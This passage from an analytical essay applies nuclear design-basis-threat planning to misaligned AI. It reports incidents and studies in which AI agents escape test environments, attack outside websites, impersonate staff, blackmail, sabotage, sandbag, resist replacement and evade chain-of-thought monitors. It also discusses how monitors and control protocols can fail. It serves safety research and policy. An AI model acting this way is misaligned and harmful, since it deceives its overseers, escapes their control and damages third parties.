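Other cases are smaller. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic told a cheaper Claude model to perform example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department flagged the tip as spam.

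### How much did the set-ups matter?

Critics argue that the testers caused some of this behavior. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled their cyber filters. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

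The most blatant prompting was in an October 2026 test by the firm Trajectory Labs. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the firm repeatedly told agents never to give up and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 agents began scanning the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, for passwords and restricted records, and later posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

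The four set-ups differed in ways that help to test these explanations:

| Tester | Internet access | Cyber or built-in safeguards | Instructions | Could the agent succeed as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents broke through | Cyber filters off | Use only the specified flaw | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Cyber filters off | No internet access, but no limits on where to look | Models had trouble reaching the target in at least two exercises |
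| AISI | Open on purpose | Cyber filters off | Attack only the simulated networks | In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that it could not |
| Trajectory Labs | Restricted, but agents got round the blocks | Built-in safeguards on | Never give up | No |

Difficulty is the most consistent factor across these cases. An open connection cannot explain what happened at OpenAI, and missing filters cannot explain the Trajectory Labs case. At OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. But difficulty does not explain everything, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

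Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It still found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise.

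Misconfiguration is a poor reason to exclude these failures from a design basis. Pipes are not supposed to break either, but engineers include pipe breaks because the safeguards are there to handle them. The critics' point matters more for estimating frequency, because nobody can use these cases to calculate how often an agent with working filters, a sensible prompt and a solvable task would attack an outsider.

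Models from at least two developers have attacked outside systems to finish their assigned tasks, at three organisations, and investigators can describe the steps. Such an attack therefore belongs in the design basis of any developer that runs similar agents. Deciding how large an attack to assume is harder. A developer that planned for 700 cooperating agents because that is the record would be treating the record as a maximum, as the designers of Fukushima Daiichi did with the height of past waves.

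### Failures seen only in tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested whether 16 models from several developers would act against the company deploying them. In the best-known scenario, a model controlled a fictional company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to have it replaced by a model with different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In control trials with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models did not misbehave. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehavior but did not eliminate it.

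Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The researchers had left the model few ways other than blackmail to prevent its replacement, and had put the motive and the means close together in a small set of emails. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% blackmail rate applies only to this contrived scenario and can't be used to estimate how often AI email assistants would blackmail people at real companies.

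The case for including blackmail in the design basis would be stronger if models still resorted to it under more natural conditions. Researchers could test this by giving the model other ways to object, scattering the evidence among thousands of routine emails, and having a different laboratory repeat the trials. A cautious planner might follow the logic of a design basis threat and include blackmail sooner, because an agent that can read private email and send its own already has the access that blackmail requires, whatever its motives.

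The evidence is stronger for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target will later install. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Socket, a software-security vendor, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside evaluators. In those evaluators' simulations, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

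Both sets of results can be correct, because few ordinary coding tasks give a model anything to gain from an attack. A model can therefore behave well across thousands of them and badly in a hacking exercise. Designers of safeguards should give more weight to the hacking exercises, because the safeguards have to stop attacks. The scenario also has a precursor in July, when one of AISI's agents attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project.

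Testers can also base a test on a real incident. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in the same ways about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped in a real one.

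### Failures that researchers induced

Researchers can also train a model to test whether a suspected cause of misalignment produces it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The training examples did not discuss AI or ethics. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the original model gave no misaligned answers, while the trained model gave them about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans.

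In the paper's most informative comparison, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The misaligned model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms an unsuspecting user.

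A team led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic tested a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that were known to be open to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

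Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

One objection to both experiments is that the researchers supplied the cause. No developer would knowingly train an assistant on thousands of hidden security flaws, or teach it to cheat before giving it tasks that reward cheating. Like the Idaho mock-up of a reactor's cooling system, the experiments show that a step in the sequence can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

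OpenAI's records show that complex cheating, including attempts to probe systems outside the task, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Training rewarded this behaviour, though no researcher had arranged it, and OpenAI thinks that may have encouraged similar conduct in the evaluations. In Anthropic's training runs, however, biased reasoning did not become more common over time, and the company found no single root cause for it.

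Attempts to make a model safer may have side effects. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

These cases support the claim that rewarded cheating can lead to more ambitious cheating. They give less support to the claim that it produces general hostility, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still pursuing high scores. A developer could make the hostility scenario conditional on evidence from its own training. If its training logs show that a model repeatedly earned rewards by cheating, the design basis would include the possibility that the model would also sabotage unrelated work. If careful monitoring finds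 little cheating, the developer would have a reason to omit that possibility, and would record what evidence would restore it.

### A long-term plan to gain power

The theoretical argument is that money, computing power and protection against being switched off would help a system achieve almost any goal that takes several years. A system with such a goal would therefore have a reason to seek them, even if its developers never intended it to, and to hide the attempt from anyone who might intervene.

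Some steps of such a plan have now appeared on a small scale. OpenAI found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped working on their own exercises and collected credentials and access that might help the group. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same exercise and a larger budget, so the project continued beyond a single run. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises but could help the rest.

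The most important missing evidence is of an aim that outlasts the task. In every case that investigators have examined closely, the agents were trying to complete an exercise or get a better score, and the behaviour lasted hours or days. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of its agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July. It would be persuasive evidence if a model gathered the same kind of resource across many unrelated tasks that did not require it, and stronger evidence if a model gave up an advantage in one task to gain a larger one weeks later.

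Nobody has reported this kind of power-seeking in ordinary work, where agents are not given impossible exercises that push them towards extreme measures. Researchers also have not shown that such an aim would survive retraining or replacement by a new model, and a plan lasting years would have to survive both.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked for it in the right way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, but its first pass looked for signs of internet access, and a model could pursue a long-term plan without leaving any. Wijk and colleagues had to leave out the questions of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and how their behaviour arose in training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

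Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in Hindustan Times, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days in July, when the agents ignored its limits and the company did not know what they were doing. But people can lose control of a system that has no plan for the future, so the incident is much weaker evidence for the scenario in which an AI tries to gain lasting power.

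A developer that requires evidence for a scenario's most doubtful step would leave the long-term plan out of its design basis for now, because there is no evidence for the lasting aim it depends on. The developer also could not dismiss the scenario as incredible, since no step is known to be impossible. It would therefore treat the plan as an event beyond the design basis and prepare for it with measures that work regardless of the model's aims, such as the ability to stop every copy at once and cancel all the passwords they hold.

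## What changes when training produces the adversary?

Once a developer has decided which AI failures to plan for, it has to describe the adversary behind them. When nuclear security planners do this, they assume that attackers get their skills and aims independently of the plant and its owner, and that police and intelligence agencies can learn enough about the attackers to describe them. The IAEA's method relies on both assumptions, since officials assess the adversaries before operators design the defences.

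Neither assumption holds for a misaligned AI model. It is an endogenous adversary, meaning that its abilities and aims depend on the defender's choices, because they come from the developer's own training. There is no finished adversary to study until training ends.

### Meltdown, coup or insider?

In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris looks for older dangers that resemble AI systems seizing power. He works on AI control, the design of safeguards intended to hold even if a model is trying to defeat them.

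Comparing AI failures to meltdowns or plane crashes has limits. Those accidents mostly come from parts that interact in unexpected ways, and no part is trying to cause them. A trained model also has few parts that a human designed and can trace. The comparison still appeals because safety engineers have the most methodical ways of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail.

In a coup, a government faces opponents it has armed and trained. Measures that make a coup harder may also make the army fight worse, much as restrictions on an AI system slow its work. Shlegeris found few specific lessons for AI safeguards in coups because the settings are so different. Officers have loyalties from outside the army and must recruit one another, whereas training shapes a model's aims and gives every copy the same ones.

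Shlegeris thinks the closest match is an employee who abuses access to a company's computers. The employer decides how much access to give, and more access makes the employee both more productive and more dangerous. Shlegeris knows of no systematic way to show that protections against such employees are sufficient. Companies mostly rely on checklists, common sense and some red-teaming, which are among the weakest methods of proof.

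### Attackers who respond to the defences

Security analysts have already argued over a milder version of the problem, in which the attackers exist independently of the defender but react to its actions. After September 2001, US national laboratories proposed that the new Department of Homeland Security use probabilistic risk assessment, the method developed for reactor accidents. For each possible attack, one common version multiplies the threat (the probability that someone attempts it), the vulnerability (the probability that the attempt succeeds) and the consequence (the harm if it does).

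In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors. He also argued that analysts who assign a probability to an attack directly, without modelling how attackers pursue their goals, can get ambiguous or mistaken results.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a simple example of how an estimate can become wrong because attackers learn it. Experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attackers learn the ranking. They avoid the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because those may be too hard. They choose the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen.

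Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B. One who can find out beforehand whether B would work will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. The expected deaths are then:

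| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can find out whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating the defences on B is better in one case and worse in the other, and the defender may not know which case applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting the defences.

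Past attack records can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine a history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, so type A looks more dangerous. But elite attackers made most of the type A attempts, and ordinary attackers made most of the type B attempts. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. Both groups do better with B, so a defender who strengthens protection against A will push attackers towards the method that works better for them. An AI developer could misread its logs in the same way if its strongest models had mostly tested one safeguard and its weakest models another.

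Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 paper provoked the exchange, defended the formula. They saw no fundamental difference between assigning probabilities to terrorists and to natural hazards, since every probability depends on what the analyst knows. Intelligence analysts could also try to allow for what terrorists know, but Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless when the attackers know things the analysts don't. A National Academies committee, in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk into parts, which is a weaker claim than saying analysts should multiply them.

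Other researchers modelled the attacker's decisions explicitly. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) did so for bioterrorism, on the grounds that terrorists, unlike natural hazards, can observe a country's vulnerabilities. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compared event trees, game theory and several other methods on one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) explored a framework for decisions with both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes.

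In models of this kind, an unpredictable defence can work better than a fixed one. If a patrol always guards the same one of two gates, an attacker who watches it will use the other, but if the patrol chooses a gate by coin toss each night, the attacker has a 50% chance of meeting it at either one. Shlegeris reports that Los Angeles airport adopted a randomised schedule and that planners have used similar methods for air marshals and coast guard patrols. He thinks the case for these methods is somewhat weaker in AI because developers know less about their adversary's abilities and strategies.

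Game theory addresses much of the criticism, and Cox himself had recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing a defence. But such models usually treat the attacker's aims and abilities as given. That suits a problem like scheduling patrols, where a better schedule changes where a terrorist attacks, but a different training process can change the aims and abilities of an AI adversary.

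### A two-step model

A small extension of Cox's approach includes training. In the first step, the developer chooses a training process, t, and a set of safeguards, s. In the second, training produces a model, m, which acts on its aims in whatever way the safeguards allow. The expected harm is:

Expected harm = Σ P(m | t) × H(m, s)

P(m | t) is the probability that training process t produces model m, and H(m, s) is the harm model m would do under safeguards s. Σ adds up the results for every model that training might produce.

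For a fixed hazard such as a flood, the formula would be Σ P(x) × H(x, s), where x is the height of the water. A higher sea wall reduces the harm from a given flood but doesn't change the probability of each height. In the AI version, the developer's choice of training changes the probabilities, and so do the safeguards if the developer uses them during training.

Suppose 10 of every 100 possible training runs would produce a model that sabotages its work, and a monitor catches 90% of these saboteurs. One run in 100 then ends with an undetected saboteur. The developer now uses the monitor in training and penalises whatever it flags. Only 4 runs in 100 now produce saboteurs, but these are better at hiding, and the monitor catches only half of them. Two runs in 100 therefore end with an undetected saboteur, up from one.

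A developer who assumed the monitor still caught 90% would calculate a risk of 0.4 in 100, a fifth of the true figure. The extra training reduces the risk only if the monitor catches more than three-quarters of the remaining saboteurs.

Small changes to the safeguards can also greatly change how a model responds to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A planner who took either figure as the model's natural rate of attack would be wrong about the other setting.

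### Abilities that outgrow the review cycle

The IAEA's suggested interval of 12 to 18 months between reviews suits adversaries who have to recruit people and buy weapons. AI abilities can change much faster. One common measure is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every four months.

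With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18. A design basis written for models that can complete one-hour tasks would still be in force when models could complete tasks of 8 to 23 hours. Even with a doubling time of seven months, task length would grow three to six times between reviews.

With a horizon 23 times longer, an attack that would take a skilled person a full working day could become feasible between one review and the next. The model does not become 23 times more dangerous, because some attacks take only minutes and others may need months of work that neither the old model nor the new one could complete.

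Developers could tie reviews to the model's ability instead of the calendar. If the safeguards have enough margin for a fourfold increase in the horizon, the next review is due after two doublings, which means eight months at the current rate, or sooner if a training run produces a jump. The IAEA already recommends an extra review when a facility changes in a way that could make an attack worse, such as switching to more highly enriched uranium. A new model is a similar change. The IAEA also lets governments design a new facility against a stronger adversary than the current assessment describes, because later upgrades can be expensive. An AI developer might do the same for safeguards that are hard to replace, such as a data centre's network.

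### Aims that depend on the tests

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from an American national-security think tank, describes a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp objects. People watched through a camera and rewarded whatever looked like a successful grasp. This training taught the arm to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

The same thing can happen when developers train a model against a monitor. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can sometimes find an intention to deceive in it. But CNAS warns that training a model to suppress such reasoning may hide the misalignment without removing it. If government buyers penalised developers whenever incriminating reasoning appeared, developers would have a motive to train it away.

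Training can also improve a model's aims. During Astra's training, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. It then tested whether this would carry over to an unfamiliar temptation. Testers gave models very difficult hacking exercises that involved finding a hidden text, and planted a second copy of the text in a service outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not built training exercises to target this test, and cautions that Astra's zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

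The IAEA's rule against counting existing defences is hard to apply to AI because training can change a model's aims for better or worse. A planner can describe a burglar without considering the vault door, but safety training is a defence that also shapes the adversary, so a model without it is a different model. The developer can test versions with and without the training, but its design basis has to state which version the other safeguards must stop.

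### A model that may know the standard

The NRC keeps the details of its design basis threat secret, but an AI developer may find this much harder. Models learn from text that can include published safety standards and research on monitoring. A model that works as a programmer inside the company may also see the monitoring code or help write it.

Even a little knowledge of how it is monitored can help a model evade detection. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it write disproportionately little there, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only the reasoning.

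Publishing a detailed description of a hostile model might help create one. CNAS cites evidence that fiction about rogue computers and researchers' discussions of misalignment contribute to misaligned behaviour when they appear in training data. A developer can filter out such documents, but a capable model might still work out the likely safeguards.

Knowledge of strong defences can also deter an attacker. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who could find out in advance whether each attack would work would attack neither target 28% of the time. Shlegeris expects a scheming model to fear exposure, as a dishonest employee does, because the developer could then restrict it. Deterrence would prevent harm for a while, but the developer would not learn that the model was misaligned and might remove the safeguards deterring it. It is therefore safer to design safeguards that work even against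 a model that knows about them, and to keep them even when nothing goes wrong.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Evidence about a model comes largely from tests, which models increasingly recognise. A design basis threat for human attackers does not depend on how they behave when they know they are being tested, because they do not usually submit to testing. The figures below come from four sets of tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, reported the first in 2025.

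| Setting | Earlier rate of evaluation awareness | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| One OpenAI training run | 2% | 20.6% |
| Some of Anthropic's misalignment tests | Under 10% (Claude Sonnet 4) | Over 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Apollo's tests, same reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rates of evaluation awareness differ between settings partly because some tests look more artificial than others. They include only awareness that the testers can detect, usually because the model mentions it in its reasoning. But all the rates rose, and there is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. According to CNAS, when Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave.

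Apollo's results for Astra show how this weakens the evidence from good test results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

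Testers can partly correct for models recognising tests. If a model misbehaved only when it failed to recognise a test, and it recognised half of them, the measured rate would be half the true rate. In its coding simulation, OpenAI looked separately at the cases where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also asked another model to tell simulated work from real work. That model mistook Astra's simulated work for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

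The correction fails if a model recognises a test without mentioning it, or if the most revealing tests are the easiest to recognise. An unguarded password or an unwatched server is tempting partly because real companies seldom leave such things exposed, which also makes it look like a test. A model that recognised 999 of every 1,000 serious temptations as tests, and behaved well in those, would look a thousand times safer than it was.

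Developers have relied on the chain of thought to check whether a model is behaving well for the wrong reasons. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said this check had become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

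These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and they do not show that it would do so without being told to. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. But Astra can now do far more without writing any reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times longer than before.

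Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the cause. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of that reasoning, and confident that the model's architecture is not responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the architecture still alarmed several safety experts. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which repeats part of its internal calculation without producing text. The experts worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The choice of architecture can therefore affect how well people can observe the adversary.

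### Copies that share one flaw

A design basis threat specifies the number of attackers, and planners keep that number realistic partly because conspirators have to find and trust one another. Copies of a model do not need to recruit each other, because if one is misaligned, the others probably are too, and they may make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. They can also communicate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

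Shlegeris points out that 90% of a large company's staff are very unlikely to all be spies, whereas every copy of an AI model could plausibly be scheming. This defeats the common practice of guarding against dishonest programmers by having a randomly chosen colleague review each code change.

Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers, of whom 10 are spies. The chance that a random author and a random reviewer are both spies is 10/1,000 × 9/999, or about 1 in 11,000. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model do the work, and there is a 1% chance that the model is disloyal. The expected number of disloyal workers is still 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. The chance that author and reviewer are both disloyal is therefore 1 in 100, more than 100 times as high as with the programmers.

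This is a common-cause failure like those in reactors and aircraft, and adding more copies of the same model as reviewers does not reduce it. A separately trained model would be more independent, but it might still share some weaknesses, particularly if its developer used similar data and tests.

### What a developer can do that a guard force cannot

Developers also have powers over this adversary that no guard force has over terrorists. They can copy the model, put it through the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does. They can change its training or decline to deploy it. Shlegeris adds that a model, unlike an employee, cannot go home and make plans on a private computer. It also sees so little of the outside world that developers can set more realistic traps for it. Because copies of a model share its flaws, catching one copy in a trap is evidence against them all.

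These powers are most useful for measuring ability. An intelligence agency has to infer whether a group could build a bomb, but a developer can give its model a task and watch. A success largely settles whether the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that it was sandbagging. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of sabotage tests but could succeed in 40% if it tried. A developer who expected 50 real attempts would plan for one success when there would be about 20.

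Shlegeris suggests training the model to do the dangerous task and measuring how good it becomes. This makes deliberate failure harder, because training rewards success and gradually changes a model that holds back. The method works best when the developer can recognise a good performance. Testers can check whether a program breaks into a server, but they may not be able to tell whether a year-long plan would succeed. Astra's undetected sandbagging shows that developers cannot yet rely on monitors to catch deliberate failure in such cases.

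Inspecting a model reveals less about its aims. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. A developer could run a million copies of such a model and learn nothing about its hidden aim if no test contained the trigger.

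Declining to deploy is the strongest of these powers, but it comes late. A model can do harm during training or testing, as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack did. Since then, OpenAI has extended its safeguards to earlier stages. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Monitors now cover all of Astra's tool use, including during training and evaluation, and can alert people who are able to stop it.

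A developer knows far more about its adversary than a nuclear plant does, but its tests can show that a model is dangerous more convincingly than they can show that it is not. The developer can raise the level of ability it assumes the model has as soon as a test reveals more. Before lowering that level, it should have evidence that the model was really trying, such as scores that stay low even after training on the task itself.

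## Which threats do current AI safety standards ask developers to withstand?

No authority has written a complete design basis for misaligned AI, but developers and lawmakers have written parts of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that name the dangers they prepare for, and the European Union and California have defined severe AI risk. These documents describe weapons and human thieves in some detail but are much vaguer about a model that acts against its developer.

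### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "tracked categories" of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A danger joins the list only if it passes all five tests, as The Decoder explains:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the ability would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build evaluations that track it.
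- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm arrives at once, or nobody can undo it.

The second test is the main reason misalignment is not on the list, because a model that sandbags distorts the measurements OpenAI would need to track sandbagging. OpenAI instead puts sandbagging, autonomous replication and bypassing safeguards in separate research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations.

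In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI could answer that a threshold nobody can measure would never trigger anything. But a developer could assume that a model has hostile intentions and measure only its ability to act on them, as nuclear security planners can when they don't know an attacker's intentions.

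Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. That wording puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is below the threshold, much as the NRC's draft guidance does by using the upper confidence bound on an event's frequency. The threshold applies regardless of who directs the attack, so it gives some protection against a misaligned model as well as a human attacker.

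### Five classes of thief

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run it without its developer's safeguards. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts potential thieves into five classes:

| Class | Type of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
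| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency or similar body | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which would probably stop attackers in the matching class. This is the closest thing in AI to a published design basis threat. It includes the kind of numbers that the NRC keeps secret, and each class combines attributes that plausibly occur together, as the IAEA requires. The acceptance criterion is weaker, because RAND doesn't put a number on "probably". The gaps between classes are also wide, so a developer that can stop a $10 million operation has no assurance that it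 can stop a $1 billion one.

The classes fit a misaligned model badly because they group attributes, such as headcount, time and budget, that go together in people but not in AI. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a headcount between those of classes 4 and 5. But they worked for days rather than years, had no budget of their own, and did not need a state to recruit them. A model that tries to copy its own weights may also start with access that an outside attacker would spend months trying to get.

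Developers now use RAND's levels to specify how much security a model with a given ability needs. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it.

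DeepMind's framework treats misalignment separately, with levels based on a model's "instrumental reasoning". At the first level, the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. At the second level, the model could undermine control despite that monitor, and DeepMind says that how to protect against this is a matter for research. OpenAI's finding that Astra can sometimes evade monitors of its reasoning makes the second level look closer than it did in 2025.

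### The actors in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, comes closest to organising its requirements around adversaries. Earlier versions listed the controls that future models would need. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now specifies the argument a developer should make and the actors it should address. These grow stronger as the model does:

| What the model can do | Whom the argument must address | Security against theft |
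|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Roughly SL4 |
| Work with sensitive access and moderate skill at subterfuge | The model itself | None stated |
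| Automate the work of top research teams | Top-tier states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the model itself | Roughly SL4 |

The last row is not quite consistent. SL4 is meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies, but a state that wanted a model able to automate research would probably make stealing it a top priority, which would put the operation in RAND's class 5. The policy partly deals with this by letting developers discount states and companies that belong to a credible safety regime. If a leading state stays outside that regime, SL4 is not designed to stop its top-priority operations.

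The table gives Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following unilaterally. For now, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3. As written, the ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded attacks by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

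In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's changelog gives two reasons. For weapons, the main danger was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and a few employees capable of theft hardly changed that. For automated research, the danger was mostly that the AI would sabotage work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

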